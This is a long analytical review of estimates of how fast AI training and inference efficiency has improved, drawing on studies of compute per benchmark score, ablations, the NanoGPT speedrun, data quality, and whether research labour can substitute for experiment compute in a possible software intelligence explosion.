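The individual lines range from 2× to 30,000× a year, and each rests on between two and eight models. The median is more reliable than the average because one extreme line hardly affects it. When a critic suggested that the result was due to two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, Scher removed both. The average fell to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. After weighing other studies, Scher's overall estimate is 20×, with an 80 per cent interval from 2× to 200×. The same critic disliked the method but forecast a fall of about 13× over the following year on Scher's measure, which is not far from Scher's estimate.

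The method is biased in a way that more data may not fix. It always selects the model that appears to have used the least compute, so a model whose compute is underestimated is likely to determine the trend line, while one whose compute is overestimated is usually excluded. An early version of Scher's analysis gave 200× a year because of a few wrong database entries. The choice of starting point can also distort the estimate. Grok 3 was the first model in the data to pass 45 points, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed it about a week later with far less estimated compute, a drop too large to reflect one week of discoveries. Ho and colleagues tried the same approach and got estimates from 2× to 400×, with a median of 10×, but they put these in an appendix because they trusted the approach less than their main method.

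### Prices and developers

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates how fast inference became cheaper between April 2024 and October 2025. It multiplies each model's price per token by the number of tokens the model used on a benchmark, because a reasoning model can be cheap per token and still expensive per answer. Among models that offered a new best combination of price and score, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about 5 a year on graduate-level science questions and 12 a year on competition mathematics.

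Competition and cheaper chips also bring prices down. To remove the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues kept only open-weight models, which anyone can download and serve, so sellers have little room for a large margin. They then divided out the fall in hardware prices. The remaining improvement was 3.2× a year for science (90 per cent interval 1.5× to 6.8×) and 3.3× for mathematics (1.4× to 7.9×). When they included all open-weight models instead of only the best-value ones, the figures dropped to 0.85× and 1.9×, and neither is clearly different from no improvement. The researchers suggest that many developers were aiming for something other than a cheap benchmark score, such as speed.

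For studying infrastructure, this price series has one advantage over training compute because a faster kernel lowers the cost of serving a model and so should affect prices. However, nobody can separate that effect in the series from the effects of smaller models or thinner profit margins.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) uses the largest dataset, which covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, none of them reasoning models. The paper relates each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, to its training compute, release period and developer. Unlike the earlier equations, its equation allows efficiency to differ between companies. The most efficient developer needed about a sixtieth of the compute that small developers needed for the same score. Even within one company, a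 model at the 90th percentile of efficiency was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th.

Progress shared by all developers came to 7.5× between the first period, centred on spring 2023, and the last, centred on late 2024, or about 3.5× a year over 1.6 years. This figure depends heavily on small developers. Applying the same formula to the coefficients for 122 models from ten major developers gives a total of only 2.2×, which is statistically indistinguishable from no progress. Splitting those models by size gives 1.7× for the smaller half and 51× for the larger half. Better methods may help large models more, or the 61 models in each half may be too few for this analysis.

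### A best guess, and newer figures

| Source | Data | Yearly gain | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.8–5.3× (95%); 1.5–64× on updated data |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Capability scores | 6× (other methods 2.7–20×) | 1–50× across model families |
| Scher | Least compute per score, 2023–2025 | 16× median, 57× average | 2–200× (80%, around an overall guess of 20×) |
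| Mertens and colleagues | MMLU-Pro scores, 2022–2025 | about 3.5× | – |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Open-weight inference prices, 2024–2025 | about 3× | 1.4–7.9× (90%) |

Epoch AI also lists a statistical estimate by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) of 3× a year, with a 95 per cent interval from 2× to 40×.

In February 2026 Anson Ho, who had worked on two of the studies in the table, reviewed this literature for Epoch AI. His best guess was 10× a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2× to 50×. This is higher than most estimates for pre-training because it includes post-training, for which there is the least evidence. Early reasoning models gave a gain of roughly 10× on some science and mathematics benchmarks, and individual post-training methods have typically given gains of 5× to 30×. But these are one-off gains, and there is too little public data to convert them into a yearly rate.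 Ho thinks it is unlikely to be a coincidence that quite different estimation methods all produce estimates of several-fold progress a year, but says that his number might change from one day to the next.

The agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of the studies use Epoch AI's data and would share any errors in it. People inside the AI companies know more but have said little. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about 4× a year in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026).

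A newer estimate is much lower. In October, Tadepalli (2026) pooled four published figures in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* and arrived at 2.5× a year, with a range of 1.5× to 7.5×. The estimate differs from Ho's mostly because Tadepalli wanted to know how quickly a fixed stock of chips could run more AI researchers, and so relied mainly on inference prices, with training studies as a supplement. Policy papers also disagree. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2× to 6×, from a 2024 study, while *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, gives 3× to 60×.

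### Missing costs

Leading companies seldom publish the training compute of their models, so the estimates rely on open-weight models and outsiders' guesses. The resulting gaps can distort a trend even when every figure in it is right. Scher's data, for example, omit OpenAI's o1 because there is no good estimate of its compute. It would have been the first model in the data at Grok 3's level, and it probably used less compute than Grok 3. With o1 included, the trend line would have started lower and fallen more slowly.

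Post-training biases the studies in opposite directions. Those based on text prediction leave it out, so they miss a large part of recent software progress. Those based on benchmarks tend to overstate progress, because the scores include the benefits of post-training but the compute figures usually exclude the compute it used. Scher thinks this exclusion was harmless for most models up to 2025, whose post-training probably used less than a tenth as much compute as their pre-training. That was already doubtful for Grok 4, which used a lot of compute in post-training, and the problem grows as companies spend more on reinforcement learning.

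Reasoning models use more compute at inference. Qwen3-30B-A3B beat its predecessor in its thinking mode, in which it writes many more tokens before answering. It costs about the same per token as the older model, so it is more expensive to use. Part of the 40× saving in training is therefore offset by higher inference costs, which a study of training compute does not measure. The offset is only partial, because the two base models were also very close in ability before any post-training.

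Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, causes the largest undercount of compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's performance for 3 per cent of the compute. A study that counts only the small model's training records a gain of more than 30×, although nobody could have made that model without first training the large one. Ho and colleagues excluded models they knew to be distilled. Including them changed the estimate only from about 6× to 5×, but companies often don't say how they trained a model, so the data probably still included some distilled models after the exclusion.

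Developers might also tune their models to well-known benchmarks. Ho and colleagues checked for this by scoring models separately on benchmarks that major companies report and on ones they do not. Models did slightly better on the reported benchmarks, by the equivalent of two or three months of progress, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Tuning probably inflates the estimates a little, but not enough to raise a true rate of 3× a year to an estimate of 16×.

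### Could the rate be nine times too high?

The most damaging criticism is of the 2024 equation's assumption that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that companies choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work. A company with unusually good methods might beat its rivals with a modest dataset and stop there, so small datasets would be associated with good results. The fitted equation would then underestimate how much data improves models and overestimate how much they improve with time.

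There is some evidence that this happened. The exponent on data (y in the equation) is about 0.37 in controlled experiments, where the methods stay fixed, but the 2024 study estimated it at about 0.04. The growth rate of data efficiency is the effect of time divided by this exponent, so an exponent nine times too small makes the growth rate nine times too high.

The factor of nine applies to the logarithmic growth rate. If it held for the whole estimate, 3× a year would become 3^(1/9), or about 1.13× a year. The 2024 paper attributes the low exponent to the scale of the models in its dataset. Ho has since conceded the general point and called the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

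Whitfill describes the factor of nine as very much a first-pass argument, since the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. The estimate could also be too low. If the companies with the largest datasets also have the best methods, the equation attributes some of the gains from better methods to data. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of progress of 45 per cent a year was estimated as 93 per cent when better methods were paired with smaller datasets, and as 16.5 per cent when they were paired with larger ones.

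A rate as low as 13 per cent is hard to reconcile with direct comparisons between models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3, from 2020, and does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI estimates the gain at 2× to 5× a year, based on how scores rise with compute among OpenAI's other non-reasoning models. A rate of 13 per cent a year would have yielded less than a doubling over the whole period. Distillation may explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

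The regression by Mertens and colleagues partly addresses the objection by controlling for lasting differences between developers, and it still gives an estimate of about 3.5× a year. It does not account for cases where a company cuts back on compute after a year in which its methods improved unusually fast. Whitfill proposes experiments in which the researcher, not the company, decides how much compute each method gets.

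### Catching up and moving ahead

Scher distinguishes catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed for an existing capability falls, from frontier progress, which is how much better methods add to the best models. The highest estimates measure catch-up progress, but the interval between capability advances depends on frontier progress. Catching up is easier because followers know that the goal is reachable, often know roughly how the leader got there, and can train on the leader's outputs. A company trying to build something more capable than any existing model has none of these advantages.

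The interval depends on frontier progress. If GPT-5's abilities become 20 times cheaper to reproduce within a year, other companies can match GPT-5 sooner, but its successor does not necessarily arrive earlier. Catch-up progress helps shorten the interval only indirectly, by making inference cheaper.

Mertens and colleagues found, in the same data, that the compute needed for a modest score fell sharply and that scale was the main driver of gains in the best score. The least compute used to reach 15 per cent on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold among major developers, and about 8,000-fold when small developers were included. The best score rose from 30 per cent for Llama 2 70B to 85 per cent for GPT-4.5, while training compute grew by a factor of nearly 5,000. On the log-odds scale they use for scores, this was a gain of 2.5, of which progress shared by all developers contributed 0.7. Larger scale alone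 would have added 2.9, but GPT-4.5 was rather inefficient for its size. The compute figure for GPT-4.5 is an outsider's estimate and could be badly wrong, but scale remained the main driver when they dropped all models with estimates of this kind.

Frontier progress is harder to measure because it requires knowing how well the methods of 2023 would perform with the computing budgets of 2026. Nobody has trained such a model, so researchers have to extrapolate from smaller ones.

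For the interval, the capability that better methods add each year at a fixed amount of compute is more useful than the yearly efficiency gain, and it seems to depend less on how it is estimated. Ho and colleagues put it at about 0.3 units a year on their scale, compared with 0.55 for the whole frontier. Their alternative estimation methods give between 0.21 and 0.40, a factor of two, while the matching efficiency estimates run from 2.7× to 20×. Errors in efficiency growth and in the capability added per doubling partly cancel because, as in the earlier calculation with the ECI, faster growth in efficiency implies that each doubling adds less capability. Statistical error still leaves a wide range, from about 0.1 to 0.5.

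On the central figures, better software supplies a little over half of frontier progress. If AI doubled that contribution while compute kept growing as before, the frontier would rise by 0.85 units a year instead of 0.55, and the interval would shrink by 35 per cent. This doubling would mean efficiency gains of 36× a year instead of 6×. Other studies give software a smaller share. Tadepalli reports that Whitfill, Snodin and Becker attribute 46 per cent of the growth in time horizons to software, in which case doubling its contribution would shorten the interval by 32 per cent. With the 28 per cent that shared progress contributes in the MMLU-Pro data, the reduction would be 22 per cent.

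### Is the rate itself rising?

If AI were already speeding up software research, efficiency should be growing faster each year. Comparing studies cannot show that it is, because the estimates for earlier and later periods measure different things. The estimate of 3× a year up to 2023 covers only text prediction and pre-training, while the estimate of at least 16× a year since then covers catch-up on benchmarks and includes post-training.

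It is better to compare periods within a single study. When Scher kept only models released from July 2024 onwards, the median rate was 17× a year, against 16× for the whole period. The weighted average rose from 57× to about 70×, a small change for such a noisy method. If anything, the regression by Mertens and colleagues suggests a slowdown. Nearly all of the 7.5× gain came between the first and second of their three periods, and the third was no better than the second. However, they left out reasoning models, which accounted for much of the later progress.

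Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, tested the change over time more directly. Using thousands of open-weight models, they estimated the best score that developers could reach with a given amount of pre-training compute, then checked whether models from the next period beat it. On four of six benchmarks this score hardly changed between mid-2024 and early 2025, but in mathematics it kept rising. The test is not very sensitive, because progress of 3× a year amounts to only 1.3× in a quarter, but it suggests that a single rate hides large differences between abilities. The shared gain was 7.5× in the regression on MMLU-Pro scores and 11× in the equivalent regression for mathematics.

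The other studies assume a constant rate, so they could not have found a rising one. Their estimates are also too imprecise to reveal a moderate change. An increase from 3× to 4× a year would fit within almost every interval in the table.

The larger obstacle is that the data end too early to show any speed-up from the coding agents of 2026. The MMLU-Pro data end in March 2025, Scher's in September 2025 and the price data in October 2025. Counts of training operations don't capture faster kernels, so their effect would most likely show up in an updated price series.

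## Training experiments that trace where the gains came from

A trend can show that a capability takes less compute than it used to, but not why. Researchers who train the models themselves can look for the cause, because they choose the method, the data and the amount of compute. In the usual experiment, called an ablation, they replace one component of a modern training recipe with an older one and train again. If the model now needs 1.4 times as much compute to reach the same loss, the newer component made training 1.4 times as compute-efficient. These experiments also avoid Whitfill's selection problem, since no company is adjusting its budget to suit its methods.

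### Small gains in small models

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports ablations of well-known changes made to language models between 2012 and 2023. The test model had 3.6 million parameters, about a thirtieth the size of the smallest GPT-2.

| Newer component | Older component | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling values before each layer | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87× |
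| AdamW, which adapts the step size for each parameter | Ordinary gradient descent | 1.67× |
| Rotary position encoding | Sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU activation function | 1.17× |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Earlier schedules | under 1.05× |

These gains are smaller in combination than the separate ablations suggest. Multiplying the separate results for rescaling, position encoding, activation function and schedule gives 3.55×, but when the researchers reversed all four changes at once, the model needed only 1.33 times as much compute. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run far worse than in the Model T because the other parts don't suit it. An ablation therefore tends to overstate a component's contribution, and multiplying several such results tends to overstate the combined gain.

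The biggest change of the period was the move from LSTMs (long short-term memory networks) to Transformers. Leading language models before 2017 were often LSTMs, which read text one token at a time and carry a running summary forward. The Transformer, the basis of nearly all current models, lets each token draw directly on all the earlier ones. Yet at this scale a modern Transformer was only 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM. Even with generous allowances for innovations they had not tested, Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a 100-fold gain. By contrast, the 2024 statistical study by Ho and his co-authors implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

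### An advantage that grows with compute

To look for the rest, they trained both architectures at a range of sizes, with Transformers from 1.6 to 29 million parameters. They then fitted a curve to each, where C is training compute and excess loss is the loss above 1.9, a floor that they assume no model can beat:

Transformer: excess loss = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: excess loss = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

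The Transformer's exponent is larger (0.093 versus 0.067), so it improves faster as compute grows. To match a Transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39. The Transformer's advantage, measured as the ratio of LSTM compute to Transformer compute, therefore grows as C^0.39, or by a factor of about 2.4 for every tenfold increase in C.

In the original results, the advantage was 6.3× at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26× at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the curves to about 10²³ FLOP, the estimated scale of the 2025 frontier, and adding the other innovations gives a total of 21,400×. The switch from LSTMs to early Transformers contributed 846×, and a correction to the way developers scaled up Transformers contributed nearly 10×. Together, these two changes make up 91 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale.

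The correction concerned how to divide a compute budget between a bigger model and more data. A 2020 study by Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI led developers to put most of any extra compute into model size. In a 2022 paper on a model called Chinchilla, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that size and data should grow in equal proportion. The two rules give nearly the same result at 10²⁰ FLOP, so the mistake had little effect until training runs became much larger. Gundlach and colleagues used published formulas to calculate the gain from the correction and did not train models to test it.

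By contrast, the modern Transformer and one with four components reversed had almost the same exponent (0.093 and 0.089). Most of the small improvements since 2017 gave roughly the same saving at any scale.

### How one idea can look like many

Suppose developers switch to a new method in year 0 and invent nothing afterwards. The method's advantage is 10× at 10²⁰ FLOP and doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. Developers increase their compute tenfold every 18 months.

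| Year | Compute used (FLOP) | Compute the old method would need (FLOP) | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁰ | 10²¹ | 10× |
| 1.5 | 10²¹ | 2 × 10²² | 20× |
| 3 | 10²² | 4 × 10²³ | 40× |
| 4.5 | 10²³ | 8 × 10²⁴ | 80× |

When each year's models are compared with the old method, efficiency grows 1.6× a year, a steady trend that looks like a stream of discoveries. If developers had stopped buying chips after 18 months, the gain would have stayed at 20×.

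The measured rate also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers, which use only part of the network on each token. They calculate that these models' efficiency grows 63 per cent a year relative to an LSTM but stays at twice that of an ordinary Transformer. Progress measured relative to 2012 could therefore appear rapid for years after the methods had stopped improving.

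### Testing the extrapolation

No one has trained an LSTM anywhere near the scale of this comparison. To match a Transformer trained with 10²³ FLOP, an LSTM would need on the order of 10²⁷ FLOP, dozens of times the compute of the 100-day run in the opening example. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the experiments covered 10¹³ to 10¹⁸ FLOP, and that the LSTM runs stopped below 10¹⁷. The curves therefore extend at least five orders of magnitude beyond the data, and the relationship between gains and scale might change over that range.

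In a revision published in November 2026, Gundlach and colleagues raised the measured gain at small scale from 6.3× to 7.9× but lowered the extrapolated total for 2023 from 6,930× to 3,360×. The unexplained part of the 22,000-fold estimate therefore grew from a factor of about 3 to about 6.5. They also found that, with the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP held fixed, the total for 2023 would be 485× if the gap between the two exponents were a quarter smaller than they measured, and 35,860× if it were a quarter larger.

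The curves fit the data closely, so uneven tuning is a bigger concern than chance. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers, and almost nobody has done the same for LSTMs. Better settings might make LSTMs scale better and shrink their gap with Transformers. Something similar happened in the optimiser comparison, where gradient descent long looked much worse than Adam for training Transformers, until later work found settings that removed most of the difference.

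The 21,400× figure is therefore unreliable, but the qualitative result is much stronger. In all their sensitivity tests, the two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the measured progress. They may also have missed some scale-dependence, because they took a constant twofold gain for mixture-of-experts models from the literature. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites one study that found a 7× gain at 10²² FLOP and another that found 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP. In both studies, the gain grew with compute.

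### Progress on a fixed stock of chips

If gains grow with training compute, part of the historical rate of software progress came from buying chips. Forethought's comparison indicates roughly how much. On the original figures, efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 as training compute grew, doubling about every 7 months. With every run held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it would have risen 155-fold, doubling every 13 months. The switch to Transformers also accounted for most of the progress at this slower rate.

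On a logarithmic scale, 155 is about half of 21,400. Halving the growth attributed to research also halves r, the returns to research. In the earlier calculation with threefold yearly growth, r falls from 1 to 0.5, and each extra ECI point would have to raise research effort by about 30 per cent instead of 15 for progress to sustain itself. With the tenfold rate that Anson Ho favours, r falls from 2.1 to just over 1. This is only a rough correction, because the factor of one half comes from pre-training, while Ho's rate also includes post-training. Ho came to think a software intelligence explosion less likely, though he does not think the bottleneck rules one out.

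Cunningham and colleagues describe a limiting case in an appendix. Normally, capability would follow the product of algorithmic efficiency A and training compute T. They replace this with

C = min(A, T) × T

so that better algorithms help only up to the level of compute available. In arbitrary units:

| Training compute T | Algorithms A | Capability C |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
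| 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 120 | 1,000 | 14,400 |
| 200 | 1,000 | 40,000 |

Between the second row and the third, AI researchers improve the algorithms tenfold, but capability does not rise. The unused ideas remain available when compute grows, so doubling compute then raises capability fourfold.

Faster kernels are unusual in this model because they raise T rather than A. When algorithms have advanced further than compute, kernels that get 20 per cent more training out of the same chips raise capability by 44 per cent, as in the fourth row. But utilisation can't exceed 100 per cent, so raising it from 30 per cent would multiply T by at most 3.3 and C by about 11, after which capability would stall again. A company could also raise T without buying more chips by moving some to its biggest training run from experiments, which use most of its research computing, but it would then run fewer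 experiments.

The main reply is again that researchers found large-scale methods because they were looking for them. In support, Cunningham and colleagues ask why nobody already knows of architectures that would produce superintelligence given enough chips. One answer is that no one has had a reason to look for them or the means to test them. Academic laboratories, which have less compute, already look to some extent for methods that suit small runs.

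Forethought adds that past scale-dependence could count for or against an explosion. It lowers estimates of how fast algorithms improved at constant compute. But if each new scale makes different methods possible, the small runs of the past are a poor guide to what AI researchers might find with the far larger stock of chips they would start with. Bigger runs also make good ideas easier to recognise. If nobody had invented the Transformer, even a badly built one would stand out today, because it might still beat an LSTM by a factor of 100, compared with 1,000 for a well-built one.

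### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, gives some evidence of what improvements people can find when they cannot increase scale. Since 2024, entrants have competed to train a small language model to a fixed loss in the shortest time on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The target loss matches that of a reproduction of the smallest GPT-2 model, and entries in the main contest may use only about 124 million parameters per token. The training text is also fixed, so entrants cannot gain from better data.

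Entrants have cut the training needed about 30-fold. They started from a 2019 design and could apply years of published ideas at once, so it is fairest to spread the gain over 2019 to 2026, which gives about 1.6× a year. Changes to the architecture contributed most, according to an AI model's rough classification of the records.

This partly supports the reply about incentives. When a contest rewarded savings at a small scale, people found many. Some only work at one scale or for the contest's target, and others came from research on larger models. But many do carry over to larger models, since the gains look similar in a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters.

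The speedrun results also cast some doubt on the small gains found in the ablations. One reader noted in an online discussion of data and algorithmic progress that broadly the same improvements had given a gain of more than 10× in the speedrun but only about 3.5× in the ablations. The speedrun model is about 34 times larger and entrants tuned it very heavily, so the difference could come from scale, tuning or both.

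The total fall since 2019 in what it takes to reach GPT-2's level is much larger than 30-fold. Cunningham and colleagues put the fall in training time at 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.5× a year, and credit it all to algorithmic progress. A similar result shows why that may be too generous. Nanochat, a training program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for 73 dollars, compared with about 43,000 dollars in 2019. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes suggests how this 600-fold saving might break down:

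| Cause | Saving | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Better data | 8× | 33% |
| Cheaper hardware | 6× | 28% |
| Better learning algorithms | 5× | 25% |
| Faster execution and other optimisations | 2.5× | 14% |

The split is an educated guess, and it is based on test scores and dollars, whereas the 700-fold figure is based on loss and time. Excluding the effect of cheaper hardware, the saving is 100-fold, or 1.9× a year. Learning algorithms would account for less than half of that on a logarithmic scale.

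### Saving operations or saving time

A speedrun entrant can cut training time by using fewer operations or by running the same operations faster. Only the second is infrastructure work in the strict sense, and it seems to have contributed very little. Estimated operations fell almost as much as training time did, leaving a factor of about 1.1 for everything else, or 3 per cent of the improvement on a logarithmic scale. The gap between the two reductions is somewhat wider in a parallel contest for a medium-sized model.

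One reason is that the starting software was already fast. By 2024 it included fused kernels and FlashAttention, which computes the Transformer's central operation while moving much less data in memory. The earlier gains can be estimated from the cost of training the largest GPT-2 model, which fell from about $50,000 in 2019 to $672 in 2024. Computing had become roughly ten times cheaper per operation, and the later run used about a third as many operations. That leaves a factor of 50,000 / (10 × 3 × 672), or about 2.5, for better use of the chips. The 2019 figures are uncertain enough that the true factor could be close to 1 or several times larger.

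Byrnes expects gains of this kind always to reach a limit. For a fixed training set-up, the total speed-up might be 20× measured from an early, careless version of the code, but only 3× measured from a version many months later that already includes some of the easy fixes. Engineers cannot repeat such gains every two years, because utilisation cannot exceed 100 per cent and a number cannot have fewer than one bit. When the hardware changes, engineers have to redo much of the work.

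That last point also explains why a contest on eight chips understates what infrastructure engineers contribute. Byrnes imagines a company that trains at 60 per cent utilisation, buys more chips and drops to 40 per cent because the chips spend longer waiting for each other. Its engineers then bring utilisation back to 60 per cent. To an outsider, the company seems to have added compute without improving its software, but without the engineers' work it would have got a third less from its chips. The growth of training compute therefore reflects a large amount of hidden infrastructure work.

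Byrnes uses the same example to question Dario Amodei's guess of about 4× a year, which would compound to 16,000× over seven years. Byrnes thinks that, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, learning algorithms have improved less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30 per cent a year. Counting the recovery from 40 to 60 per cent as algorithmic progress and then multiplying by the growth in compute would count the same gain twice.

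This accounting is uncertain. Byrnes says he has no experience training language models. Readers' comments persuaded him to raise his estimate from 3–5× to 10×, and the larger mixture-of-experts gains that Forethought cites would account for most of that 10× on their own. Amodei may also have meant only the recent rate, and he knows of results that his company has not published. Byrnes's count leaves out reinforcement learning and the methods that let models handle long documents, which he considers important but hard to express as efficiency gains.

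### Is it mostly the data?

The ablations held the training text fixed and measured how well models predicted it, so they could not detect gains from better data. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that better data produced most of the gains. Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same architecture and training set-up as Meta's Llama 2 but performs far better. Millidge attributes nearly all of the difference to data. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, whereas Qwen3 was also trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions. Companies also pay experts to write questions and worked answers, and they build copies of websites in which models can practise. Two suppliers of such data, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of around a billion dollars.

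Millidge calls this evidence "just vibes", and it has gaps. Qwen3's dataset was also bigger, and heavy spending on data shows that companies value it, but not how much it improves capability. To settle the matter, Millidge proposed training models with old and new recipes on old and new data, using the same compute.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) separates the effects of data and training recipes, using one public dataset and one public recipe for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an open model from the research institute Ai2, and the datasets from web pages linked on Reddit to UltraFineWeb, which uses a trained classifier to pick out useful pages. Patel and Han trained models with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and scored them on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. The newest data gave a 12× gain and the newest recipe 3.7×. On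 a logarithmic scale, about two thirds of the gain came from data.

Here too, the gains do not multiply. Multiplying the separate gains would give 12 × 3.7 = 44×, but changing both together gave 1.57× a year, or about 15× over the six years. Patel and Han describe the two effects as mostly independent because adding them explains 88 per cent of the variation in test scores. The combined saving in compute can still be much smaller than 44×, since effects that add in test scores need not multiply in compute.

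The largest run was more than a million times smaller than the 100-day run in the opening example, and the balance could be different at that scale. Careful data selection helps a small model more because it has little capacity, whereas a large one can learn from the good parts of a dataset even when much of the text is mediocre. Strict filtering would also mean training a large model on the same pages dozens of times. Forethought cites a study in which the benefit of filtering shrank as compute increased, until using all the data was best. Recipes may become more valuable with scale, because much of the work on them went into keeping very large runs stable. The results also depend on the tests used. The Pile, a collection rich in scientific papers, code and legal opinions, gave worse results than the older Reddit-based data on these English questions, but might well give better results on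 harder technical ones.

Scale-dependence and better data can both matter. In the discussion of Millidge's essay, a co-author of the ablation study said that its results did not show that data explains the remaining gap, and offered little evidence about what drives capability in general. The gains from better data could also depend on scale, if better data changes the slope of the scaling curve. Epoch AI adds in its review that capabilities kept improving in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by old methods becoming more effective at larger scales.

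The difference matters for AI improving AI because data work depends less on ever larger training runs. An AI system can filter a dataset in many ways, train a small model on each version and keep the best, although the results may not hold for large models. It can also write practice tasks and check the answers. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that data shortages would slow an intelligence explosion but probably not stop it. The gains Patel and Han measured came mainly from choosing better parts of the same web archive, and that source will eventually run out. Further progress would have to come from new data, including synthetic data, which their experiment did not test.

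## Spending and staffing records: does research wait on computing power?

An AI system that filters a dataset in fifty ways has to train fifty models to learn which version is best. New architectures and optimisers need trials too, because nobody can work out in advance how well they will perform. A company could therefore have a huge number of AI researchers, most of them waiting for chips. Sceptics of a software intelligence explosion expect this wait to grow, because each gain would take more experiments as ideas got harder to find.

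### Easy and hard substitution

The strength of this objection depends on how well research labour can replace experiment compute. Economists often use a production function in which one number, the elasticity of substitution σ, sets how easily one input replaces the other:

R = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

R is research effort, K is experiment compute and L is research labour, human or AI. All three equal 1 today, and the weights of one half are a convenient assumption. If σ is above 1, labour can largely replace compute. If σ is below 1, research needs both inputs, and with compute fixed, adding labour raises research effort only up to a limit. If σ is 1, the formula becomes K^½ × L^½, which has no such limit and is close to Greenblatt's equation, with its exponents of 0.45 and 0.55.

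Suppose labour rises tenfold while compute stays fixed. With σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and research effort rises to 1/(½ + ½ × 1/10), or 1.8 times its old level. With σ = 2.58, research effort rises to 4.6 times its old level.

| σ | Labour × 10 | Labour × 1,000 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | no ceiling |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no ceiling |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
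| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The middle rows differ little at ten times the labour but widely at a thousand times, so even a very good study of how much today's AI assistance helps would reveal little about σ. Full automation could increase labour by something like a thousandfold. Davidson and Houlden's simulation, for example, starts with 30 AI researchers for each human, each thinking 30 times as fast.

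### What wages and chip prices reveal

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from company records up to 2024, starting in 2014 for DeepMind, 2016 for OpenAI, 2022 for Anthropic and 2023 for DeepSeek. They show that with σ below 1, progress on a fixed stock of chips could keep accelerating only if ideas got easier to find as algorithms improved, which they consider fairly implausible.

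Their method assumes that companies minimise the cost of their research. If the price of computing halves while wages stay the same, such a company raises its compute per employee by a factor of 2^σ. With σ = 2, compute per employee quadruples and spending on it doubles. With σ = 0.5, compute per employee rises only 1.4-fold and spending on it falls by 29 per cent. So if compute's share of the budget rises when computing gets cheaper, that suggests σ is above 1, and if the share falls, that suggests σ is below 1.

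Computing got much cheaper relative to wages over the decade, and the companies used so much more of it per employee that its share of their budgets rose. This gives a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for errors in the data. On this estimate, labour and computing are strong substitutes.

The second version of the analysis counts experiments instead of operations, and assumes that a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as the frontier training run. The price of such an experiment rose faster than wages because training runs grew faster than computing got cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, as buyers do when they cannot manage without something. In this version, the estimate of σ is −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but zero is well within the margin of error. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve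 nothing without extra experiments.

The second estimate has a serious problem because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute and set it at a third of training compute for every company and year. This fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments at one third, and they warn that the result could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the regression, as a control and, divided by three, inside the quantity to be explained. This almost guarantees a close fit (R² is 0.98), and the estimate of σ depends on whether headcount moved with wages and chip prices at a given level of training compute.

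Whitfill and Wu argue that if the first version were right, adding training compute as a control should not have changed σ, as it did. But a control that forms part of the outcome will shift the estimate of σ in almost any dataset, so this test cannot distinguish between the two versions.

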